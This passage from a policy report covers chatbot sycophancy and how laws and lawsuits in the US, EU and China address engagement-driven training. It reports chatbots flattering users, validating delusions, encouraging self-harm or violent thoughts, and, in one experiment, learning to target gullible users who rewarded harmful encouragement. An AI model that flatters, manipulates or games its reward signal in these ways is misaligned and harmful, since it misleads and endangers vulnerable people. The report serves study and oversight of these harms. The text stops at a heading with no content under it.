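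From a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Any user base that large includes many people with psychosis, so these figures are not counts of people harmed by ChatGPT.

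OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers related problems in sections on hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users, and mental health conversations with simulated users. None of the headings in its chapters on safety and alignment mentions sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it under another name. Without a standard sycophancy score in every card, outsiders can't easily tell whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

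OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) adds a benchmark called MentalHealthBench. Both cards also have a section, under hallucinations, on how the models perform in cases that users flagged. This is a safer use of negative feedback than training on it, because developers can use complaints to find possible errors and have someone other than the user judge whether the answer was wrong.

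### Chat logs from 19 people

Developers' averages give little information about the users harmed most. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 such users in detail. The Stanford-led team collected 391,562 messages, either from users who reported psychological harm from chatbots or from their families. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

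The researchers drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote and had Google's Gemini 3 apply them to every message. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The average across participants was just over 70%. People with very long logs count for more in the first figure. For example, if a chatbot flatters one user in 85% of 9,000 messages and another in 55% of 1,000, the rate is 82% of all messages but 70% for the average user.

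Both figures are based on a broad definition of sycophancy that includes summarizing what the user has just said to show understanding. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, and a good therapist does it too. More troublingly, the chatbots told users in 37.5% of their messages that they or their ideas had grand significance. One chatbot assured a user that an insight was the kind that becomes worth billions of dollars.

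The labels also contain errors. Gemini's labels matched the majority view of human reviewers on 78% of 560 decisions. Because the subject is sensitive, two researchers checked every message that Gemini had labeled as expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed only 82 of 133. The headline percentages are therefore rough, but errors of this size wouldn't change the finding that flattery was frequent.

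The chatbots' responses to people in crisis were inconsistent. After 69 confirmed messages about suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, according to the study's main analysis, although one passage in the study gives 17%.

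Moore and colleagues also examined how long conversations continued after different kinds of messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, because people who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk about love and talk for longer.

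However, even a correlation between declarations of love and longer chats is dangerous when a developer trains on engagement. A reward model trained to predict whether a user will keep talking could give high scores to declarations of love, as Meta's did to goodbyes, even if the declarations had never prolonged a chat.

The study can't show how often chatbot users become delusional because of how the team selected its participants and logs. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others. The team also excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. People who came to no harm, or were too ill to take part, could not have been included.

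The study also had no comparison group. If the same chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in 80% of their messages to everyone, sycophancy alone couldn't explain why these 19 people had become delusional. Even if the rate for other people were 30%, the gap might arise because users who present grand theories tend to get grand replies. A better study would compare these logs with those of similar people who used the same model just as heavily and stayed well. Developers have the data for this, and Moore and colleagues urge them to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

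The logs provide little evidence about the April update in particular. Of the chats whose model the team could identify, 81% were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, but the April version of GPT-4o was withdrawn after only a few days. GPT-5 also showed signs of sycophancy and delusional content, and the team had too little data to compare the two models. The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied some of the logs, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of that time, so one would expect it to appear often even if it were no worse than other models.

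Long conversations remain hard to test. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, starts from the premise that collections of ordinary chats don't capture the long, emotional exchanges of vulnerable users. A developer that tested only single answers could score well on a sycophancy test and still miss how its chatbot behaves after hundreds of messages.

### How users notice flattery

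Many people notice flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit for 73 words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, after the rollback.

Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately bad business ideas to see whether it approved. Others asked a rival chatbot the same question or asked it again with the opposite slant. To get franker answers, users gave ChatGPT standing instructions to challenge them, or phrased questions without revealing the answer they hoped for. One user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether bananas had caused an illness, because ChatGPT would agree that they had.

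These methods take effort and some prior suspicion. The study sampled people who discuss the subject, so it can't show what share of users notice flattery. Someone who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion, as participants in the *Science* experiments often did, has no reason to post about it.

Users may also be wrong about when a chatbot changed. One Reddit user remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, which is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

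Reddit users disagreed about whether flattery was bad. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour and about 9.5% expressed negative ones. They counted emotional words from a standard list, a method that can mistake a sarcastic "wonderful" for praise, so the near tie doesn't mean much. The individual accounts are more informative. Some people said that ChatGPT's validation helped them recognize abuse or get through a mental health crisis. One person lost all motivation for a project after realizing that ChatGPT's praise for it was worthless.

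The researchers conclude that developers should adapt the amount of affirmation to the situation instead of trying to eliminate it. That seems sensible for someone who needs comfort after a death. It is much harder to apply to people in distress who also hold a dangerous false belief, because they may value validation most when they most need someone to disagree.

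## Rules on what social media feeds and investment software may optimize

Social media companies ranked posts by users' reactions long before chatbot developers trained on thumbs-up clicks, so legislators have had more time to respond to social media feeds. Financial regulators have also tried to stop firms from using investment software that benefits the firm at customers' expense.

Meta's system for ranking posts predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end. It then combines these predictions into one score, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The simplest such score would be a weighted sum, like the rewards in chatbot training.

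A like is an explicit signal and finishing a video is an implicit one, and how a platform weights them can determine what people see. Suppose a teenager has an 80% chance of finishing a video of a street fight and a 5% chance of liking it. For a guitar lesson, the chances are 40% and 15%. If the platform weights the two signals equally and adds them, the fight ranks higher, with a score of 0.85 to 0.55. If it counts only likes, the lesson ranks higher, with 0.15 to 0.05.

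### Europe's preference for explicit signals

The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (July 2025) favour explicit signals. They explain how online platforms can meet their duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on such platforms.

The Commission defines "implicit engagement-based signals" as activity data used to infer preferences, such as viewing time and click-through rates. A platform should use these signals to recommend content to minors only with safeguards, and only after assessing whether doing so is in the minors' best interests. It should prioritize "explicit user-provided signals", which include chosen topics, surveys, reports of bad content and buttons such as "show me less".

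The guidelines also discourage using data from outside the platform, or data so extensive that they capture most of what a minor does on it. They recommend that platforms let minors permanently reset their recommendations, and that platforms prioritize accuracy, diversity, inclusivity and fairness when setting a recommendation system's objectives.

These guidelines are recommendations, but the Commission will use them as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has met its duty. Following them doesn't guarantee compliance. Most small companies are exempt. The guidelines cover a chatbot built into a social network but probably not a stand-alone chatbot, because the law defines a platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public.

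"Prioritise" is a vague instruction when a score combines several weighted signals. A platform could give explicit signals 51% of the total weight and claim to have complied. It could also give them 90% and still rank videos mostly by viewing time, if explicit signals barely differ from one video to the next.

Another problem is that few people answer surveys, so a platform that wants to rank every video by satisfaction has to guess most of the answers. YouTube explained in a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, that it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The survey answers are explicit, but the predictions may depend heavily on viewing behaviour. The Commission's definitions don't settle which kind of signal a predicted answer is.

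### Evidence on ranking by stated preferences

The research the Commission cites includes *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter by Milli and colleagues (2025). In February 2023, the team collected, for each of 806 users, the ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking put first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets in random order.

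Of the political posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the most recent ones, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by re-ranking the same posts by whether each user said they wanted to see them. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to prefer posts from their own side.

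This is decent evidence that explicit signals can improve a feed, but the test was easy. Each user had rated every post, so the researchers didn't have to predict any answers. They also chose ten posts from only about 20, which left little room to exploit flaws in the measure. A real platform chooses from millions, and people who make videos would soon learn what earns a good survey answer. Goodhart's law suggests the gains would be smaller there. The study also didn't follow users to see whether the new feed made them better off.

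Explicit signals are not necessarily safe to optimize. Patients' survey answers would count as explicit signals under the Commission's definition, but Medicare withdrew its survey questions about pain over fears of overprescribing.

Asking people what they want helps when they act on impulse, as when someone can't look away from a fight, but not when they can't judge what is good for them. A 14-year-old with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more diet videos. The Commission partly addresses this by separately asking platforms to prevent minors' exposure to risky recommendations, including content that promotes dieting, regardless of which signal produced them.

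### California and New York restrict the data

California's 2024 Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or ranks several pieces of media from other users based on information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or their device. A platform may not give such a feed to someone it knows is a minor without a parent's verifiable consent. It must also let parents limit access to the feed, with a default limit of one hour a day. By January 2027, platforms must follow state regulations on assessing whether a user is a minor.

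There are exceptions for private messages, for media or creators the user has expressly requested, and for the next item in a creator's existing series if it doesn't play automatically.

SB 976 restricts the inputs to a ranking system but not its objective. Its definition of an addictive feed doesn't mention addiction or engagement. A feed that used a teenager's viewing history to find the best chemistry lessons would count as addictive, but a feed that showed every teenager the videos with the longest average viewing time apparently would not, because it would use no information about the viewer.

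SB 976 also conflicts with the European approach. A survey answer is information the user provided, so a platform that followed the Commission's advice and ranked videos by teenagers' survey answers would probably need parental consent in California. Showing videos from a particular creator the user asked for is exempt, but recommending videos similar to one the user said they enjoyed probably is not.

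New York enacted a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in June 2024 and announced detailed rules in July 2026. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that the rules restrict children's access to feeds based on their previous likes or engagement, so New York also treats explicit signals (likes) and implicit ones (engagement) alike. Large platforms must use outside systems to check ages, and they may not send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. The compliance date is January 25, 2027 (Kalau, 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*).

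Removing personal data from feed ranking has drawbacks as well as benefits. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some adult Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. The drop in time spent is roughly what California hopes for, but the study included no minors and doesn't show whether chronological feeds would improve teenagers' health.

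### Whether ranking posts is speech

The main legal objection to these laws is that they violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which content to exclude or demote as protected expression. It left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, challenged SB 976 that year and failed to block its rules on feeds. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that result in September 2025. It reasoned that some feeds may express a platform's message while others reflect users' preferences, so each company would need to present evidence about its own system. According to the court's summary of *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the judges also rejected the argument that "addictive feed"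 was too vague. They thought a separate provision on hiding like counts was probably unconstitutional, but they could remove it without striking down the rest of the law.

Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules on feeds, finding that the companies were unlikely to win. The companies had described their feeds as a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He said the companies weren't deciding what was interesting, because a model predicted it from each user's past behaviour.

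He contrasted this with a rule against nudity or hate speech, which people write because they think such content is bad. SB 976 applies later, when the system ranks the content those rules allow, and doesn't stop platforms from enforcing the rules.

The companies also argued that their employees had made an expressive choice by telling the algorithm to maximize engagement. This is the part of the case closest to a rule on what an algorithm may optimize. In the district court, Davila found that the companies had not shown that setting such an objective was expressive by itself. If higher courts agree, a legislature could restrict some objectives without meeting the demanding tests for restrictions on speech.

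The companies also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs to those doctors. Davila considered that case different because a sales pitch is already speech, and the data only made it more persuasive. In his view, a personalized feed had no message for the data to improve.

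Critics disagree with the ruling for different reasons. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls it a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief that focuses on teenagers. In it, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups argue that the law violates teenagers' own rights by denying them tools for finding what others have posted. That argument doesn't depend on whether a company expresses anything when it ranks posts.

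The mirror comparison also has a weakness, because two companies with identical data about a teenager could produce very different feeds if one gave more weight to comments and the other to likes. Twitter's ranking was more like a distorting mirror, since it showed people angrier political posts than they said they wanted. A state could cite that distortion as a harm, and a company could argue that choosing the weights is an editorial judgment.

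The ruling is preliminary, and the companies have appealed. Davila later refused to suspend the law during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would irreparably harm them, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California filed its arguments with the Ninth Circuit in October.

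### California's new law for under-16s

In September 2026, California enacted a second law, AB 1709, for users under 16. It bars platforms from offering them certain features, including endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). The original bill would have banned under-16s from social media altogether. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that lobbied for the change, welcomed the narrower version (EPIC, 2026).

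A rule about features is much easier to enforce than a rule about objectives. An inspector can open the app and see whether the next video starts by itself, without access to ranking weights or internal experiments. But a platform could comply with a feature rule by adding a "next page" button and still choose whatever keeps teenagers watching longest.

AB 1709 takes effect in January 2027. Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits against it in early November, again on First Amendment grounds, according to Associated Press' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026). Meta sued even though it had agreed in August to make similar changes as part of an $18 billion settlement with US states.

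### The SEC's proposal on investment software

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) came closer to writing a rule on what software may optimize when it proposed *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics by Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers* in July 2023. One of its concerns was that trading apps could learn from customers' behaviour how to prompt them into trades that earned the firm money but did not benefit the customers.

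The proposal would have required a firm to check whether each covered technology it used in dealing with investors took the firm's own interests into account. If one did, the firm would have had to determine whether this put its interests ahead of the investors'. If so, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it.

Suppose an app ranks funds with this formula:

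score = value to the investor + *k* × fee to the firm

Fund A is worth 7 to the investor and pays the firm a fee of 1, while fund B is worth 6 and pays a fee of 4. If *k*, the weight on the fee, is 0.5, fund B scores 8 and fund A scores 7.5, so fund B ranks higher although fund A is better for the investor. The firm could eliminate the conflict by setting *k* to zero. It might neutralize the conflict by keeping the fee in the formula but adding a check that prevents any fund from outranking one that is better for the investor.

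Critics thought the proposal was far too broad. It covered any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted against it, objected that this could include spreadsheets and ordinary mathematical formulas. The definition of a conflict was also broad, covering any technology that took any of the firm's interests into account. A firm might have had to review and document hundreds of harmless tools to find a few harmful ones.

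Peirce and many financial firms also objected to the limited role of disclosure, a common way to handle conflicts of interest in US securities law. The SEC answered that disclosure may not work when software adapts to each customer faster than anyone can explain it. The warning labels that failed to reduce the influence of flattering chatbots give that answer some support. There was also a reason to define technology broadly, since a simple formula can steer investors as effectively as a neural network, as the fund example shows.

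The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. In its notice, the agency gave no reason specific to this one and said only that it did not intend to issue final rules. The withdrawal was largely political. The commission had approved the proposal three to two, and after the 2024 election the two opponents became part of a new majority. The legal risk had also grown, because in June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's rules on private fund advisers, which relied partly on the same section of the law.

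### Drafting rules that can survive

The SEC's definition was so broad partly because it started with the technology. A chatbot rule that covered every use of feedback to improve a product would also be too broad, since it would apply to a developer fixing errors that users had reported. A narrower rule would name the signal and the use, for example by forbidding developers to reward a model for predicted return visits.

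A rule aimed only at conflicts of interest would also leave a gap. The SEC's test would catch optimizing for return visits more easily than optimizing for thumbs-up clicks, although both can reward flattery. A developer that optimizes for return visits is fairly obviously serving itself, especially if it sells advertising, while one that optimizes for thumbs-up clicks can say it is giving customers what they asked for.

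Because California's first law set out its rules in separate provisions, the Ninth Circuit could remove the one on like counts without disturbing the rest. That would have been harder if the legislature had written a single general duty.

It is unclear how far Davila's reasoning would extend to chatbots. Training a model to follow a company's written principles resembles content moderation, because people at the company decide what a good answer is. Training it to maximize predicted clicks leaves that decision largely to users, as a personalized feed does. But a feed arranges other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers, and a developer could argue that any rule on training restricts what the developer may say through those answers. Unlike a personalized feed, a reward model trained on everyone's clicks also doesn't reflect any one person's preferences.

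## Chatbot laws and lawsuits that reach optimization

Chatbot laws mostly restrict what a chatbot may say, usually to children, while feed laws mostly restrict a platform's data and features. New York's latest chatbot law bans flattery of minors but doesn't mention thumbs-up clicks, return visits or any other training signal. A developer can still train on all of them if the finished chatbot stays within the rules.

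The table sorts the main provisions into output rules, objective rules, limits on design features such as a chatbot's memory, and requirements that the developer assess, audit or disclose something.

| Provision | Kind of rule | Who it protects |
|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B: no flattery or sycophancy | Output rule | Minors, and adults whose age the operator hasn't checked |
| New York S9051B: no outputs that put engagement above safety guardrails | Output rule that refers to an objective | The same |
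| New York S9051B: no use of personal details from earlier sessions | Limit on a design feature | The same |
| Most state companion-chatbot laws: reasonable measures against manipulative engagement | Mainly a limit on design features | Minors |
| All 12 companion-chatbot laws: tell users they are talking to an AI | Duty to disclose | Everyone |
| California's September 2026 law: risk assessment and independent audit | Duty to assess and audit | Minors |
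| California AB 1064 (vetoed): no putting validation above accuracy or safety | Output rule that refers to a priority | Minors |
| China's 2025 draft: no making addiction a design goal | Objective rule | Everyone |
| China's 2025 draft: no training on interaction data without consent | Limit on training data | Everyone |
| EU AI Act: no harmful manipulation | Output rule, judged by aim or effect | Everyone |

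### New York's ban on flattery

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S9051B, lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. One is any design feature that generates "outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others include claiming to be human, offering personal opinions and encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

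Although the law uses the word "companion," it covers any generative AI system that converses in text or speech and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, but it exempts customer-service bots and research or technical tools only if they can't respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover homework tutors and coding assistants. The law still covers a general chatbot that a teenager uses for homework.

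S9051B defines 14 terms, but not flattery or sycophancy. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that the opening line of their short story is excellent. If it is, most people would call that honest praise, but the law doesn't specify whether accuracy is a defence.

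Researchers can't settle the definition of sycophancy for the courts, because they use several themselves. The Stanford-led study of delusional chat logs counted summarizing what a user had just said as a sign of sycophancy. Good tutors do this often, so they would repeatedly break the law under that definition. A narrower definition, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, would exclude ordinary tutoring, but New York would then have to prove that the belief was false.

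The definition matters because the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by message, child or feature. If a chatbot flattered minors in 1% of a million messages and each of those 10,000 messages counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. If those messages went to 2,000 children and each child counted once, it would be $50 million.

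A penalty of that size could change how developers train chatbots even though the law doesn't mention training. A developer that found its thumbs-up reward was causing flattery would have a financial reason to reduce the reward's weight. It could instead keep the reward and give the chatbot stricter instructions whenever a minor is using it, much as OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o complaints by changing the system prompt.

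### Engagement and guardrails

S9051B comes closest to a rule on training objectives in its ban on outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The wording is odd because developers optimize engagement through training, not through a single output. The ban can be read in at least two ways.

On the first reading, New York has to show that a particular reply broke a guardrail in order to keep a child talking. This would be hard to prove because a transcript rarely shows why a chatbot wrote something.

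On the second, it has to show that training on engagement made the chatbot less safe overall. This can be tested if the developer has trained versions with and without the engagement reward. Meta compared such versions for heart reactions and found slightly more unsafe answers with the reward. A regulator with similar figures for a chatbot used by New York teenagers could argue that engagement had superseded safety, but it would first have to rule out chance.

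Both readings depend on the chatbot's own guardrails, which is a weakness because a developer that sets few of them leaves little for engagement to supersede.

### Memory, data and age checks

S9051B also limits memory. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to build an apparent relationship with a child. But if a girl told a chatbot about her eating disorder on Monday, it couldn't use that information on Tuesday to be more careful about diet advice.

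The memory limit applies to what the chatbot does during a conversation, so it probably doesn't stop a developer from later training on the same conversation. The law's remedies could still affect training, because a court can order a company to give up its gains from a violation, including by destroying "unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained in such data". If a court decided that a company had unlawfully obtained children's reactions to flattering answers, it might order the company to destroy a reward model trained on them. That would hurt the company more than most fines, since it might also have to destroy the chatbot trained with that reward model.

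Operators may provide the banned features only to users they have established are adults, and a user's own claim is not enough. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Adults who don't go through a check should therefore get the same chatbot as children, one that doesn't flatter them.

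According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, Gonzalez developed the bill with the nonprofit Common Sense Media and the state attorney general's office. The attorney general's office will also enforce the law. Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, has called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, though his praise is less persuasive because his organization worked on it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the state Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups.

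### Engagement limits in other states

New York already had a milder law on companion chatbots, one of 12 such state laws compared in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The comparison lists no limit on training signals among the laws' main requirements.

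All the laws except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties when the user is a minor. These generally include taking "reasonable measures" to prevent manipulative or maximizing engagement. Tobey and colleagues give offering points or rewards as an example of such engagement. Inspectors can see a points system, just as they can see the autoplaying videos covered by California's social media law. Users can't see a training reward for predicted return visits, but it could have a similar effect. A state could argue that such a reward maximizes engagement, and the developer could reply that it took reasonable measures by removing points and adding break reminders.

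Connecticut's law is much stricter than one requiring reasonable measures. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Suppose a provider knows from testing that its chatbot gives a forbidden kind of answer once in 100,000 conversations with minors. The provider might have taken every reasonable measure, but the chatbot would still be capable of giving that answer.

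The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", a definition that better fits a general assistant that many people confide in.

Most of the added duties apply only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado requires providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia does too, but only in proportion to the risk that a feature will generate sexually explicit material. On August 11, 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules that may affect how the state enforces its law.

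Some protections extend to adults. All 12 laws require providers to disclose that their chatbots are AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Oregon requires providers to draw on clinical best practices when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. These duties may help a person in crisis, but disclosure probably does little about flattery. In the warning-label experiment, a banner identifying the chatbot only as an AI had no detectable effect.

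Protecting only minors works poorly when the problem lies in training, because developers often train one model for everybody and then add safeguards for teenagers. Suppose minors give 5% of a chatbot's thumbs-up clicks. A developer could discard those clicks and still use the other 95% to teach the model to flatter, and teenagers would use that same model. To protect minors, a rule on training objectives would have to cover adults' clicks too or require a separate model for minors.

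### California's audits and its vetoed bill

In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of several kinds of harm, including putting validation of a child's beliefs or wishes above accuracy or the child's safety, and optimizing engagement in a way that overrode the chatbot's guardrails. The engagement clause is much like the later New York provision.

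The bill's validation clause described sycophancy better than New York's undefined "flattery" does, because it would have allowed accurate and safe praise. It still regulated the chatbot's capabilities rather than its training, so a developer could have trained on thumbs-up clicks and tried to correct the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors' use of these products. His objection had some merit under the foreseeable-capability test, since no current developer can promise that a chatbot will never validate a child's mistaken belief.

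According to Levy, the law that Newsom signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess their models' risks to children, show what they did to remove the dangers, and let an independent auditor check whether they comply.

An audit could reveal more about training than a ban on flattery would. An auditor who saw the reward weights and A/B results could ask whether unsafe answers increased when the developer gave user approval more weight. But an auditor who saw only the finished chatbot's average scores could miss a problem that badly affected a few users, as the standard tests did in Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users. A developer could also pass an audit that checked only whether it had written a risk assessment.

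### Design goals in China and manipulation in the EU

In December 2025, China's internet regulator addressed objectives more directly in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and emotion. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. The rule restricts objectives, so a provider would break it by adopting one of these goals even if no user became addicted.

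A design goal is harder to inspect than a training signal. A company that trained on predicted return visits could say its goal was a useful product and that dependence was an unwelcome side effect. An inspector would need memos or testimony about what managers wanted, and a memo setting a target for daily users might not mention dependence. A rule against rewarding predicted return visits would be easier to check because the reward is written into the training code.

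The draft also barred providers from training on users' interaction data without their separate consent. Thumbs-up clicks would probably count as interaction data, so this provision comes closer than any other in the table to naming a training signal. Like California's first feed law, it restricted data regardless of purpose. A developer would have needed consent to learn from complaints about wrong answers, but with consent it could have rewarded flattery. The measures that took effect on July 15, 2026, are a later text, so the draft's clauses are examples of how to write such rules, not a guide to current Chinese law.

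Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

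Unlike most US chatbot laws, Article 5 protects people of every age, but its threshold for harm is high. In the *Science* experiment in which people discussed their own conflicts, flattery made them slightly less willing to make amends. A court would be unlikely to call that significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded someone to stop taking necessary medication might qualify.

It is also unclear whether flattery that a model learned from clicks is "purposefully" manipulative if no one at the company intended it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out the simulated users who would reward harmful encouragement. That looks purposeful, although the model was rewarded only for pleasing its users. Article 5 separately forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it does not list gullibility, the trait the chatbot used to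 identify those users.

### A warning letter from 42 attorneys general

State attorneys general can act against chatbot companies without chatbot-specific laws, because every US state already bans deceptive business practices and many also ban unfair ones. Deception requires a misleading statement or omission, while unfairness can cover a harmful design even if the company described it honestly. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* argued in early 2026 that other states could adapt Kentucky's claims under their own consumer and privacy laws.

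In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI to demand stronger safeguards and more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* lists signatories from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

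The letter objected to "sycophantic and delusional" responses. *Attorneys general warn OpenAI, Google, and others*, an article on the marketing news site ContentGrip, says these included responses that reassured users about dangerous thoughts or validated hallucinations. "Sycophantic" here covers encouragement of any harmful belief as well as flattery, much as it does in OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 update. The term describes a kind of output, so it would apply whether the behaviour came from thumbs-up training, the original training text or a badly written system prompt.

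A letter can't compel a company to act, but a company that has received a detailed warning about sycophancy can't easily claim later that it hadn't heard of the problem.

### The subpoena to OpenAI

On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. Unlike the letter, the subpoena compels a response. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) puts the coalition at 42 states. Its membership differs from that of the group behind the letter. *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* (ConsumerAffairs) reports that California led the investigation with New York, but California had not signed the letter.

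The subpoena covers documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, minors, older users and the internal policies that govern OpenAI's models. It also covers sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

Of all the legal steps so far, this one seems the most likely to show which feedback signals OpenAI trains on. Its topics could cover the weight of the thumbs-up reward, the A/B tests that favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o and OpenAI's later, undisclosed change to how it uses feedback. Investigators can ask about a training signal even if no law prohibits it. But companies usually hand over such documents confidentially, so the public may learn nothing unless a state sues or publishes its findings.

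OpenAI said it was cooperating. A spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) said, "We take the concerns raised by state attorneys general seriously." In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, had opened its own inquiry into chatbots' effects on children.

### Florida's suit

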